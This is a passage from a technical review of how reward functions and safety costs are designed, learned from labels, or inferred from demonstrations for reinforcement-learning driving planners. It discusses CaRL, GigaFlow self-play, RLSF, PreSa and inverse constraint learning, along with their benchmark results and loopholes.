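RC_t is the percentage of the route the car completes in that step, so a whole trip earns at most 100 points. Each p is a soft penalty, a factor that equals 1 while the car meets a requirement and falls towards 0 when it does not. Soft penalties cover behaviour the car should normally avoid but may need in an emergency, such as exceeding the speed limit to escape a crash. Hard infractions, such as a collision, end the episode, so the car earns no more points. T is an extra penalty applied when that happens, and it is 1 point for a collision or running a red light and 0 for other hard infractions.

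The table applies the formula to single steps on a 1-kilometre route, with ten steps per second, as in CaRL's training. At 10 m/s the car covers 1 metre per step, or 0.1% of the route.

| What the car does | RC_t | Product of soft penalties | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drives at 10 m/s in the middle of its lane | 0.10 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Drives at 10 m/s halfway between the lane centre and the marking | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
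| Does the same shortly after a near miss | 0.10 | 0.5 × 0.5 | 0.025 |
| Drives at 15 m/s, which is 4 km/h over a limit of 50 km/h | 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.075 |
| Drives at 10 m/s in the oncoming lane | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Waits at a green light | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Hits another car, with the near-miss penalty already in force | 0.10 | 0.5 | −0.95, and the episode ends |

Speeding does not pay, because the same car driving exactly at the limit would earn about 0.14.

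Three principles guide the design. First, the total reward is finite, so a car cannot keep earning points by standing still. Second, the reward specifies what to do, not how to do it, and contains no rule-based planner. Third, the behaviour that maximises the reward also maximises the metric used to evaluate the car. In CARLA that metric is the driving score, the percentage of the route completed multiplied by a factor that shrinks with every infraction. The reward can therefore inherit any gap in the metric.

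The discount factor acts as a hand-set weight on crashes, though the formula seems not to have one. CaRL uses γ = 0.99 per step, so a car that collects 0.1 per step and has plenty of route left can expect a discounted total of 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10 points. If it crashes, it loses those 10 points plus T, or 11 in all. If it waits five seconds, the same reward arrives 50 steps later and is multiplied by 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605, a loss of about 4 points. If no soft penalty applied, a policy that maximised this sum perfectly would go rather than wait whenever the chance of a crash was below 4/11, or about 36%. Without discounting, the car would lose nothing by waiting and 51 points by crashing halfway along the route. Jaeger and colleagues rely on discounting to make the car prefer an early arrival, but it also determines how much crash risk the car will accept to save a few seconds.

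### How well the simple reward worked

The main test used 36 CARLA routes of 1 to 2 kilometres, each with 5 to 21 dangerous situations of seven types. The planners received the true positions of everything around them, not camera images. Jaeger and colleagues varied the mini-batch, the number of recorded steps PPO averages over in each policy update. Large mini-batches matter because they let many simulators collect data in parallel. The table gives the driving score, with the standard deviation over five training runs.

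| Reward | Mini-batch of 256 | Mini-batch of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Roach (shaped) | 34 ± 7 | 2 ± 2 |
| CaRL (simple) | 21 ± 11 | 38 ± 3 |

At the usual batch size the shaped reward did better, which fits the view that a policy needs hints early in training. At the larger batch size it failed almost completely. On many routes the policy stayed still, which scored well for position and heading, and by the end of training it had begun to accelerate but could not yet steer. Jaeger and colleagues suggest that averaging over more steps smooths out the random variation that would otherwise help a policy escape such behaviour. Longer training might have fixed the problem. The best results for the two rewards, 38 and 34, also differ little given the spread between runs.

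The stronger argument for the simple reward is that driving performance kept improving with more training data. CaRL's score rose from 31 to 64 when training went from 10 million to 300 million samples, with a mini-batch of 16,384. Roach with its published settings scored 22 and hit other vehicles about seven times as often as CaRL. The two systems also differ in the amount of training and in how far they can see, so the 42-point gap does not measure the effect of the reward alone.

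PDM-Lite, a planner made of hand-written rules, did better still. It scored 73 and had half of CaRL's rate of collisions with vehicles, though it drove more slowly, averaging 12.5 km/h against 16.4. It read the type and settings of each upcoming dangerous situation from the simulator, which no real car could do, and then applied rules written for that type. Jaeger and colleagues reasonably object that this works for a handful of situations and will not extend to the variety of real roads.

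They also tested CaRL on nuPlan, a simulator that starts from recordings of real traffic. It scored 91.3 when the other vehicles replayed their recorded movements and 90.6 when they reacted to the ego vehicle, the best results among the learned planners compared. PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner that cannot change lanes and does little more than follow its lane and check for collisions, scored 92.8 and 92.1. Neither result is much evidence of how the planners handle difficult traffic, because Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) show in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* that following the lane and checking for collisions is enough for a high score on this test.

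A second version of CaRL beat PDM-Closed, with scores of 93.9 and 93.1, but its reward was a weighted sum of progress, time to collision, speed and comfort, in the proportions that nuPlan's own metric uses. Jaeger and colleagues also doubled the training data. They do not recommend this reward in general, because a parked car does well on everything except progress. In nuPlan the car starts each scene at the human driver's speed, so training does not get stuck. In CARLA the same kind of reward made driving worse.

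### Manoeuvres that nobody specified

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) trained a driving policy in GigaFlow, a simulator built at Apple, to let manoeuvres emerge from training. It used self-play, in which one neural network drives every actor in the scene and learns from all of them. The policy drove 1.6 billion simulated kilometres in under ten days, and training used no human driving data. The reward encouraged reaching goals, avoiding collisions and keeping to the lane, and it penalised harsh acceleration and running red lights or stop signs. It had no term for merging, overtaking or choosing a gap.

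Each actor received its own random weights on these terms. Some therefore drove cautiously, others tended to run red lights, and a few would drive against traffic. No actor could see another's weights or destination, so the policy had to cope with drivers with unknown intentions.

The policy learned manoeuvres that nobody had described to it. In one test, an obstruction closed all but one lane of a highway. After 100 million steps of experience, summed over all actors, the cars left their lanes and crashed. After 10 billion steps they sometimes merged from the farthest lane, and after 100 billion every car merged reliably. The final policy beat the best specialised planners on the CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax benchmarks without training on data from any of them. Jaeger and colleagues caution that the Waymax result may overstate the policy's performance, because the route it was given revealed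 which lane the human driver had used.

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also report more than 3 million kilometres between incidents in their own simulator, with less random disturbance than in training and every actor set to put safety first. It is an achievement that copies of a careful policy rarely hit each other over that distance, but the figure does not measure how often the policy would crash among people. The researchers say that claims about real roads must wait until someone has transferred such policies to real cars.

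### Near misses

A collision penalty does not depend on how narrowly a car avoids a collision. A car that passes a cyclist with about ten centimetres to spare gets the same penalty as one that leaves two metres, and the closer pass may have saved time.

Defenders can reply that training discourages near misses without a separate penalty for them. Suppose simulated cyclists wobble, so that passing at 20 centimetres ends in a crash once in fifty attempts. If the penalty for a crash is 11 points, that pass loses 0.22 points on average, and the policy learns to leave more room without any clearance rule. GigaFlow provides evidence of this. Its value network, trained alongside the policy to estimate the future reward from any state, gave low values to positions from which the car would close on another vehicle at high speed. The region of danger shifted as the car's speed changed, which the fixed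 ellipse in Chirra and colleagues' hand-written cost could not do.

Penalising only outcomes discourages risky manoeuvres by the right amount only if simulated people wobble, brake and misjudge as often as real ones. In a simulator where everyone moves predictably, passing within a hand's breadth of someone is perfectly safe. Distelzweig and colleagues trained a PPO policy by self-play with a reward for reaching the goal and penalties only for collisions and leaving the road. On nuPlan, it scored 91.5 out of 100 for avoiding collisions and 62.5 for time to collision, against 97.9 and 93.8 for PDM-Closed. The policy avoided most crashes but often came close to one, as we would expect if the objection is right.

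CaRL penalises near misses directly. If a constant-speed forecast shows the car hitting another actor within one second, CaRL halves the car's reward for the next 500 steps, or 50 seconds. With the earlier figures, the car loses about 5 points, more than the 4 it would lose by waiting five seconds. A perfect maximiser that would otherwise accept a 36% chance of a crash to avoid the wait would now wait, provided the forecast predicted a collision from the risky move. In this example, the car's caution comes from a penalty on how it drives, not from the penalty on the outcome.

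### Traffic made of copies

Another weakness of self-play is that a policy may learn to avoid collisions specifically with copies of itself. Distelzweig and colleagues tested this with two rewards, the simple one described above and a complex one that adds terms for comfort, lane keeping, speed and reversing. The complex reward also has a heavier collision penalty. At 10 m/s, the penalty is 1.5 times the reward for reaching the goal under the simple reward and 4 times under the complex one, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of shaping.

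They trained a policy on each reward for 100 billion steps and tested it in 1,000 scenes chosen for their difficult interactions. The policy trained on the simple reward caused almost no collisions when it drove among copies of itself. Its collision rate was about ten times as high among vehicles controlled by the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard set of car-following rules, and did not steadily improve with training. The policy trained on the complex reward showed the same pattern with a wider gap. These results are mild support for simple rewards, and stronger evidence that neither kind of reward keeps a policy from colliding more often in unfamiliar traffic.

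Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, show that such a policy can fail to learn right-of-way rules. They tried to reproduce GigaFlow's approach on a map of Tartu in Estonia, where they hope to deploy the result. In 63 scenes, two cars approached a junction or roundabout on a collision course, one on the main road and one behind a give-way line. The cars never collided, but in 59% of the scenes the one on the main road gave way. When the researchers hid the give-way lines from the policy, its behaviour changed in only one scene. Two copies of the policy can settle priority in any way that works for both, but a human driver on the main road expects the other car to stop.

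Defenders answer that more varied training narrows the gap. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* itself credits GigaFlow's random weights with doing so, though it notes that designers must then choose the range of weights and run an enormous amount of training. Training on more varied roads also helps. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) reports collisions in 34.6% of tests among Intelligent Driver Model traffic after self-play on 100 maps. Adding half an hour of recorded human driving reduced this to 22.4%. Using 10,000 maps without human data reduced it to 9.0%, a large improvement but still far too high for a road.

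### Counting the penalties

The CaRL formula fits on one line, but its p and T stand for a list that fills an appendix. Six infractions end the episode:

- hitting anything
- leaving the road
- running a red light
- passing a stop sign without stopping
- straying more than 30 metres from the route
- staying blocked for more than 90 seconds

Five soft penalties cover driving outside the permitted lanes, distance from the lane centre, speeding, time to collision and comfort. These bring the total to eleven items, or sixteen if the six comfort thresholds are counted separately. Several describe how the car drives rather than the result. Jaeger and colleagues say that without the lane-centre term the car still learns to drive, but it ignores lanes and its driving looks unnatural.

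The designers also changed the list when they moved to nuPlan. They dropped the penalties for red lights and stop signs, partly because nuPlan's metric ignores both, so the reward has the same gap as the metric. They also had to add a term, because the policies drove aggressively to make quick progress and did less to avoid collisions. Scenes in nuPlan last 15 seconds, and a car that finishes its route early has no further reward to lose. The new term is a survival bonus of 0.4 points for each of the 150 steps, with the rest of the reward scaled down to 40%. Even a simple reward can have a loophole, and the designers found this one by looking at how the car drove.

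Sisask and colleagues found another gap, in their penalty for running red lights. The penalty applied when the car crossed a red stop line, but each line covered only the lane entering the junction. In about 16% of the 110 red-light violations they examined, the car swung into the oncoming lane and drove round the end of the line without a penalty. They propose a further penalty for driving through a junction on red. GigaFlow, whose network is ten times the size of theirs, ran very few red lights with what they believe is a very similar reward, so scale may sometimes hide such a gap.

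The best reply to this count is that the items differ in kind from a list of manoeuvres. Most are traffic laws or quantities that a program can measure directly, and none refers to an aggressive lane change or a risky overtake. The collision penalty already covers any new way of causing a crash, so the manoeuvres that Chirra and colleagues worry about need no separate entries. It does not cover duties towards other people that can be neglected without a crash. Sisask and colleagues would like to reward giving way at a stop line, but they have not found a general method for deciding whether a car has done so.

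Some developers combine learning from outcomes with hand-written checks. The hybrid planner of Distelzweig and colleagues lets the rule-based PDM-Closed drive until each of its candidate trajectories would cause a collision, leave the road or make no progress. The learned policy then proposes actions, and the planner simulates the best of them for one second and scores the results before choosing. Among Intelligent Driver Model traffic in the difficult scenes, the hybrid scored 48.5, against 46.7 for the learned policy and 24.0 for the rules. In randomly chosen scenes it scored 65.8, against 58.8 for the learned policy and 63.7 for the rules. *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026), from the truck developer PlusAI, describes a similar arrangement. Its simulated drivers learn to let others merge without any rule about politeness, but a separate safety layer checks the planner's trajectories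 for collisions before the truck follows one.

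## Learning the cost from labelled driving

Sisask and colleagues could not find a general way for a program to decide whether a car has given way, yet a person watching a replay can usually tell. People also recognise aggressive lane changes and risky overtakes without being able to state the exact gap, speed and warning that would have made them acceptable. Supporters of learned costs therefore ask an evaluator only to label pieces of driving as safe or unsafe, and a program learns a cost function that reproduces the labels.

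The designer of a written cost must imagine each unsafe manoeuvre beforehand, whereas an evaluator who labels driving judges the manoeuvres the policy produces as it trains. If the policy starts to exploit a loophole in the learned cost, the evaluator will see the result and label it unsafe, and the next version of the cost can close the loophole.

### From labels to a cost

Chirra and colleagues' method, Reinforcement Learning from Safety Feedback (RLSF), alternates between two stages. In the first, the current policy drives a batch of trajectories and the evaluator labels some of them. In the second, the program fits the cost to the labels collected so far and improves the policy with PPO-Lagrangian, using the learned cost in place of a hand-written one. The evaluator works between rounds, so they never have to react in real time. The designers still choose the limit c_max.

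The evaluator watches a whole trajectory, which the program then cuts into segments of k steps for labelling. A segment counts as unsafe if it contains any unsafe state. Chirra and colleagues considered asking for an overall impression, or for a judgement based on the number of unsafe moments, but expected people to answer those questions less consistently. Longer segments require fewer labels but make it harder to work out which state made the segment unsafe.

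A neural network estimates p, the probability that a given action in a given state is safe. A segment of k steps is safe only if every step is safe, so the probability that it is safe is the product p₁p₂…p_k. The standard way to fit the network is maximum likelihood, which means choosing the weights that make the evaluator's labels most probable. The loss is −log(p₁p₂…p_k) for a segment labelled safe and −log(1 − p₁p₂…p_k) for one labelled unsafe.

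This fails on long segments. Some of the test tasks have 500 steps, and if an untrained network gives each step a 0.5 probability of being safe, the product is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵¹. The loss for an unsafe segment is then almost zero, so the network learns nothing from it. If the network later gives every step a probability very close to 1, the product also approaches 1, and an unsafe label produces an enormous correction. When Chirra and colleagues tried to minimise this loss directly, the gradients quickly vanished or exploded.

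Their remedy is a surrogate loss that is easier to minimise than the original. For unsafe segments, it replaces 1 − p₁p₂…p_k with (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_k), whose logarithm is a sum with one term per step. In practice, the program splits every segment into single steps, gives each step its segment's label and trains an ordinary classifier on the result. The surrogate loss is never smaller than the original, because (1 − p₁)…(1 − p_k) ≤ 1 − p₁ ≤ 1 − p₁…p_k and the loss rises as these expressions fall. Reducing the surrogate therefore lowers an upper bound on the original loss, although the two losses need not have the same minimum.

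This remedy makes many labels wrong, because the surrogate treats every step of an unsafe segment as unsafe, including the harmless ones.

### How a safe state gets marked unsafe

Chirra and colleagues work out what a perfect classifier would learn from these labels. Let d_g be how often a state and action occur in segments labelled safe, and d_b how often they occur in segments labelled unsafe. The best estimate of the probability of safety is

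p = d_g / (d_g + d_b).

The learned cost is 1 if p is below one half and 0 otherwise. A state therefore gets a cost of 1 when it has appeared more often in unsafe segments than in safe ones.

Suppose an evaluator labels 100 whole trips behind a slow lorry. In 40 trips the ego vehicle stays behind the lorry. In 20 it pulls out when an oncoming car is 300 metres away, passes quickly and returns to its lane with plenty of room. In the other 40 it pulls out with the oncoming car at the same distance, but passes slowly and returns just in front of that car. The evaluator labels these 40 trips unsafe.

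| State | In safe trips (d_g) | In unsafe trips (d_b) | Estimated p | Learned cost | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following the lorry | 60 | 40 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| Pulling out, oncoming car 300 m away | 20 | 40 | 0.33 | 1 | 0 |
| Returning with plenty of room | 20 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Returning just in front of the oncoming car | 0 | 40 | 0.00 | 1 | 1 |

Pulling out is harmless here, but it usually came before something dangerous, so the learned cost treats it as unsafe. If c_max is zero, the car may never overtake. Another 20 labelled overtakes that ended well would raise p to one half and correct the mistake, but a policy that has learned to avoid pulling out will rarely produce them. Chirra and colleagues suggest that this feedback loop is one reason their policies became too cautious when the program kept only recent labels. When a dangerous state is wrongly treated as safe,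 the mistake tends to be corrected, because the policy visits that state and the evaluator then labels it.

Single-step segments remove the problem. The evaluator would label pulling out as safe all 60 times, and only the late return as unsafe.

Because these mistakes all make the learned cost more cautious, Chirra and colleagues can prove a safety guarantee. An unsafe state never appears in a segment labelled safe, so its d_g is zero and the learned cost always marks it as unsafe. The learned cost is therefore never lower than the true cost, and a policy that keeps the learned cost within c_max also keeps the true cost within c_max.

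The proof assumes that every state appears in the labelled data, since p is undefined where d_g and d_b are both zero. No finite set of labels can cover real driving, where positions and speeds vary continuously, so the network has to interpolate between labelled examples. The proof also assumes that the evaluator never makes a mistake. Random mistakes do limited harm if there are enough labels, because an unsafe state keeps its cost of 1 as long as the evaluator mislabels it as safe less than half the time. Consistent mistakes are worse. If people regularly misjudge how fast an oncoming car is approaching, adding more labels will only reinforce the network's error.

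### Choosing which trajectories to label

A policy in training produces far more driving than anyone could label, so RLSF shows the evaluator only novel trajectories, those with at least a set number of states unlike any labelled so far. To test whether a state is novel, the program multiplies the numbers that describe it by a random matrix and keeps only the signs of the results. These signs form a short code that similar states tend to share. A state is novel if no labelled state has the same code.

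The number of queries then falls without any schedule, because a policy that has stabilised seldom reaches new states. In one comparison, novelty sampling learned better with about 1,950 queries than random selection, or selection by the network's own uncertainty, did with a budget of 2,000. A shorter code reduces the number of labels needed by treating more states as alike, but a dangerous state may share a code with a harmless one that the evaluator has already seen.

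### Results on robots and in the Driver simulator

Most of the tests used simulated robots. In 11 benchmark tasks, the robots had to run without exceeding a speed limit, stay inside a boundary, or reach a target or push a block to it without hitting obstacles. RLSF was compared with PPO-Lagrangian, which was given the true cost, and came within about 80% of its performance in seven tasks. The comparison was demanding because it set RLSF's average over six runs against PPO-Lagrangian's best single run. On the two block-pushing tasks, RLSF earned only about half as much reward as PPO-Lagrangian. Two other methods that learned from feedback did worse overall than RLSF, even though they received a label for every trajectory.

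Violations still occurred in the tasks where c_max was zero. In one of them, a robot circling inside a boundary broke the limit in 1.9% of steps, compared with 0.4% with the known cost. But PPO-Lagrangian with the true cost also broke the limit in several tasks, so imperfect optimisation probably explains some of the violations.

The learned costs could also be reused. Chirra and colleagues trained a four-legged robot with a cost learned from a much simpler robot, after leaving out the measurements specific to the simpler robot's body. The four-legged robot committed no more violations than it did when trained with the true cost, although it earned somewhat less reward. A similar result for cars would let developers label driving once and use the learned cost for several models of vehicle.

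To reduce excess caution, Chirra and colleagues tried adding a constant to c_max. This raised the reward in the task where they tested it. The safety guarantee holds only if the constant is no larger than the learned cost's overestimate, which nobody knows in advance.

In the three Driver scenes, RLSF's violation rate was comparable to that of PPO-Lagrangian with the true cost, and much lower than that of a policy trained only on reward. This shows that the whole loop of driving, labelling and refitting can work in simple traffic, but it is weaker evidence that people can teach a car what is unsafe.

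One reason is that the evaluator was a script applying the hand-written cost, so the network was learning to reproduce a formula its designers already had. That formula assigned no cost to a fast oncoming car just outside the ellipse. A person might have labelled that car dangerous, and the learned cost could then have been better than the hand-written one. The experiment could not detect such an improvement because it counted violations with the same formula.

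The segments were also only one step long. An untrained policy drove so badly that almost every longer segment would have contained something unsafe, leaving the evaluator almost no safe segments for contrast. Chirra and colleagues' main advance over earlier methods is labelling longer segments, but they did not test this on driving. Using one-step segments also requires a very large number of labels, as their counts of labelled trajectories show.

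| Scene | Trajectories shown | Labels at 100 steps each | Time at one label a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked road | 6,242 | about 624,000 | 173 hours |
| Lane change | 3,511 | about 351,000 | 98 hours |
| Overtake | 2,912 | about 291,000 | 81 hours |

A labelling tool that let an evaluator mark the start and end of each unsafe stretch would cut the time. At 20 seconds per trajectory, each of the three scenes would take between 16 and 35 hours. A company could manage that, but the result would be a safety cost for only one simple simulated scene. By comparison, the robot tasks with one label per trajectory needed only about 650 to 4,200 labels.

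Chirra and colleagues acknowledge both the burden of state-level feedback and the use of simulated, noise-free labels as limitations, and they recommend experiments with human subjects.

### Learning from whole drives

*TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2025) removes the need to know the limit. Low, Gong and Kumar point out that leaving the lane is acceptable at low speed to avoid a pothole or an animal, but not at high speed on a clear road. Even if a program can measure the time spent outside the lane, that measurement does not determine how heavily to penalise it or how much to allow. An evaluator can still accept or reject the drive as a whole.

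TraCeS uses the product that RLSF had to abandon. It gives each step a factor between 0 and 1, and the product of the factors is the estimated probability that the drive has not yet become unacceptable. To keep training stable, it sums the logarithms of the factors, sets a minimum for each one and accepts labels at checkpoints during the drive. The cost of a step is minus the logarithm of its factor. If the designers want at least 90% of drives to be acceptable, the total cost allowed for a drive is −log 0.9, or about 0.105, so a single step with a factor of 0.9 uses all of it.

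Each factor also depends on a running summary of the drive so far, whereas RLSF scores each state and action in isolation. This should suit driving, where the same sideways movement can be a considerate lane change or a reckless one depending on what came before. However, TraCeS was compared with RLSF on eight robot tasks, none of which involved traffic. TraCeS earned more reward in six and needed fewer labelled trajectories in six. RLSF was often too cautious. In one task with a cost limit of 25, its average cost was 1.6, compared with 16.2 for TraCeS.

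Li, Ruan and Geng (2026) returned to the Driver simulator in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*. They found RLSF overly conservative on the blocked road and the lane change, and suspect that learning from segments makes it overestimate costs. Their results are compatible with those of Chirra and colleagues, because the earlier work had also found a much larger overestimate when segments were longer, in a task with small obstacles.

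Li, Ruan and Geng also found the opposite error in methods that learn costs from comparisons. These methods typically use the Bradley–Terry model, which was also used for the consensus preferences in the Reasonable Crowd data. Training teaches the model which of two trajectories is worse but does little to teach it how much worse, and that difference affects whether the average cost is within a limit. Suppose nine trips are each 0.5 below the limit and the tenth, which ends in a chain of collisions, is 9.5 above it. The average is 0.5 over the limit. A model that puts the tenth trip only 2 above the limit still ranks all ten correctly and places each on the correct side of the limit, but its average is 0.25 under the limit, so the policy would be approved.

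The remedy requires the model to place unsafe trajectories well above the limit instead of just above it. In the two driving scenes, the resulting policies had average costs of 0.07 and 0.08, under the true limit of 0.1, and performed about as well as policies trained with the known cost. The policy trained on the standard model exceeded the limit. Requiring too large a distance made policies overcautious in the robot tasks, so the value has to be chosen carefully. The method also assumes that human feedback is consistent and free of noise.

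### Labels from real people

*Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (Gong, Varakantham and Kumar, 2025) used human labels for two driving tasks in a simple highway simulator, crossing an intersection and making a U-turn. People compared pairs of recorded segments by how well the car completed the task and, separately, labelled each segment safe or unsafe. In another round, they gave an overall preference based on both. The method, PreSa, adjusts the policy directly, without building a cost function. It makes the actions in safe segments more likely and those in unsafe segments less likely, while following the preferences about the task.

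People then judged the trained policies without knowing which method had produced each trajectory.

| Training method | Intersection, judged safe | U-turn, judged safe | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreSa, with separate safety labels | 87% | 83% | 85% |
| Overall preferences only | 80% | 73% | 77% |
| Safe RLHF, which learns reward and cost models first | 70% | 55% | 63% |

The comparison supports asking about safety separately, but the test was small, with ten trajectories per method across three training runs. If that means ten from each run, PreSa's lead over overall preferences is about five trajectories in sixty. Its lead over Safe RLHF is more convincing. Even the best policy's driving was judged unsafe about one time in seven by the people it was meant to satisfy.

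Gong and colleagues also used scripted labels and simulated robots to test how many labels the method needs and how many mistakes it tolerates. With 100 pairs of segments it failed to learn safe behaviour, while 2,000 pairs worked almost as well as 10,000. When they reversed a random 10% of the safety labels, all four test policies stayed within their cost limits. At 20% one policy exceeded its limit, and at 30% two did. These results are fairly reassuring about careless labelling, but random reversals do not represent errors that most people share.

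Such shared errors are plausible because people can miss danger, even if recognising it is easier than defining it. *Offline Reinforcement Learning using Human-Aligned Reward Labeling for Autonomous Emergency Braking* (2025) describes a program that automatically labels the safety of recorded driving. On a sample of real driving data from Audi, its labels differed moderately from a human annotator's, and it flagged unsafe states that the annotator had missed.

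Unlike RLSF, PreSa also leaves engineers without a separate cost to inspect, correct or reuse in another vehicle, because it absorbs the safety judgements into the policy.

### When raters need a written guide

Waymo, the robotaxi company, has released a larger set of human judgements. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes 4,021 recorded scenes, such as animals on the road or cyclists losing control, chosen because such scenes make up less than 0.03% of ordinary driving. For each of the 479 validation scenes, the dataset includes trained raters' scores, from 0 to 10, for three possible five-second trajectories.

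The raters follow a guide in which each trajectory starts with 10 points and loses 2 for a fault of safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for unnecessary braking or inefficiency. Raters may deduct more when several faults occur together. The labelling instructions therefore contain a written cost, with weights of 2 and 1. By these deductions alone, a trajectory with a near miss scores 8, the same as one that brakes unnecessarily and drives inefficiently. The guide sets the deduction for a near miss, but the raters still decide what counts as one, which is the hardest part to write down.

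*Poutine* (2025) presents a driving model whose last stage of training used these scores as the reward, on 416 of the rated scenes. The model won Waymo's 2025 challenge with an average score of 7.99, but it had already scored 7.91 before that stage, so most of its ability came from earlier training. The scoring method also limits what a model can learn from such training. A trajectory close to a rated one receives that rating, and the score falls quickly with distance, but never below 4. A harmless manoeuvre that no rater considered can therefore score 4, the same as a disastrous one.

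The survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) concludes that preference-based training depends critically on which pairs of trajectories people compare and on how well the comparisons reflect real human preferences. Some developers reduce the expense of human comparisons by having a vision-language model, which interprets images and text, choose the preferred trajectory, as in *VL-DPO* (2026).

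### Preferences and takeovers

People may prefer one way of driving over another for reasons other than safety. *Finetuning Generative Trajectory Model with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Li, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes TrajHF, a system for matching a planner to a chosen driving style. TrajHF learned from 3,835 driving clips that people had classed as aggressive, and its reward increased as its planned trajectory got closer to the human driver's.

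Training brought the planner closer to the aggressive style. Five professional annotators compared it with its earlier version on 199 clips, without knowing which was which. On average, they judged the new trajectories to match the style at least as well as the old ones in 75% of cases. The figure was 65% for a planner trained by plain imitation of the same clips. Li, Ren and colleagues had chosen those clips because the earlier planner departed from the style there, so the figures do not measure performance in ordinary driving. In one example, the earlier planner stays behind vulnerable road users while a vehicle approaches in the opposite lane. After training, the planner moves into that lane to pass them.

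Chirra and colleagues want a safety cost to discourage overtakes of this kind, among other behaviours. TrajHF shows how faithfully a planner can learn whatever its annotators are asked to judge. Nobody asked them about safety, so TrajHF does not show that people's safety judgements are unreliable, but it strengthens the case for the separate safety labels that Gong and colleagues collected.

TrajHF first used manual annotation to find suitable clips, but found it inefficient and switched to using takeovers, moments when a human driver takes control from the automated system. Other researchers use takeovers as a direct signal of what a car should avoid. *From Learning to Mastery* (2025) trains a real vehicle on the road with a person ready to intervene, and gives lower value to actions that led to an intervention. *Improving While Deployed* (2026) treats the driving in the six seconds before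 a takeover as a negative example and the human's driving afterwards as a positive one.

Takeovers are easy to collect because the driver labels the trip by driving. They also come from real traffic, unlike simulated labels. But a six-second window has the same defect as a long segment in RLSF. If the car follows its lane perfectly for five seconds and then drifts towards a cyclist, the program marks all six seconds as undesirable.

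Drivers may take over for reasons that have nothing to do with danger. TrajHF sorts takeovers into six classes, including "too conservative" and "too aggressive". A program that treats every takeover as a safety label would learn that waiting behind a cyclist is unsafe whenever impatient drivers take over. And if a driver misses a hazard and the car gets through by luck, there is no takeover, so the program has no negative example.

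## Inferring the cost from safe demonstrations

The fourth approach uses no negative examples, unlike learning from takeovers, which mark driving that someone rejected. Its supporters argue that careful drivers respect an unwritten safety cost and that their ordinary driving reveals it. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of drivers who choose their own speed limit and minimum gap based on the traffic, the weather, the rules of the road and social norms. If a program could recover those limits from recordings, nobody would have to write rules or label driving as safe or unsafe.

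### What a driver passes up

Constrained reinforcement learning finds a policy from a given reward and cost. When the cost is unknown, inverse constrained reinforcement learning can infer it from the reward and some demonstrations. If a driver could have taken a faster trajectory but did not, something on that trajectory was probably forbidden. For example, a driver who stays behind a tractor while the opposite lane looks empty gives some evidence that overtaking there is unsafe.

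Inferring the cost from demonstrations requires knowing the reward in advance. Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations*, explain that behaviour alone does not show whether someone is obeying a constraint, maximising a reward or doing both. For example, a driver at 90 km/h may be keeping to a speed limit or saving fuel. Assuming a known reward is reasonable for driving if Chirra and colleagues are right that the reward is easy to specify.

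Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this reasoning into a calculation. They assume that people choose trajectories with higher rewards more often, but not always. Let C be a set of forbidden states and actions. If a trajectory ξ with total reward R(ξ) breaks no constraint in C, its probability is

P(ξ | C) = e^R(ξ) / Z(C),

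and otherwise it is zero. Z(C) is the sum of e^R over all permitted trajectories, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. The likelihood of several independent demonstrations is the product of their probabilities.

If C forbids anything a demonstrator did, the likelihood is zero. Otherwise, the likelihood rises as Z(C) falls, because the rewards of the demonstrated trajectories are fixed. The C with the highest likelihood therefore rules out as much high-reward driving as possible without ruling out any demonstration.

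### Ten trips through a small grid

An invented road grid shows what this calculation can determine. Three parallel streets, each four cells long, meet only at their ends.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main street | Start | School gate | Bus stop | Goal |
| Side street | Road | Road | Road | Road |
| Back street | Road | Road | Road | Road |

A car moves one cell at a time, never doubles back and receives a reward of −1 per move. The trip takes 3 moves by the main street, 5 by the side street and 7 by the back street. Ten careful drivers all take the side street.

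| Forbidden cells | Chance that one driver takes the side street | Likelihood of all ten trips |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.117 | 0.0000000005 |
| School gate | 0.881 | 0.28 |
| Bus stop | 0.881 | 0.28 |
| School gate and one back-street cell | 1 | 1 |

The data are strong evidence that something on the main street is forbidden, but they do not show whether it is the school gate or the bus stop. More trips from the same start to the same goal would never show which one it is. The difference matters when a car comes out of a driveway between the two and has to pass the bus stop to reach the goal.

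Demonstrations of other trips can help locate the constraint. If careful drivers leaving that driveway do pass the bus stop, the constraint must be at the school gate. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) uses this approach, searching for a single constraint that explains demonstrations of several tasks with different known rewards.

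### Forbidden or merely unusual

The last row of the table shows a more serious weakness, because the maximum-likelihood answer forbids the back street, which is safe but slow. If only the school gate were forbidden, there would be a 28% chance that all ten drivers avoided the back street, so its absence from the data is unsurprising. But forbidding it as well raises the likelihood of the data to 1. Scobee and Sastry point out that if any set of states and actions can be forbidden, the best fit forbids everything that no demonstrator did. A car with such a cost would not make rare manoeuvres that safety requires, such as swerving onto the verge to avoid a lorry.

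Safe drivers seldom perform unsafe manoeuvres, but there are also many safe manoeuvres they seldom perform. Both kinds are missing from the recordings, so the recordings can't be used to tell which are unsafe.

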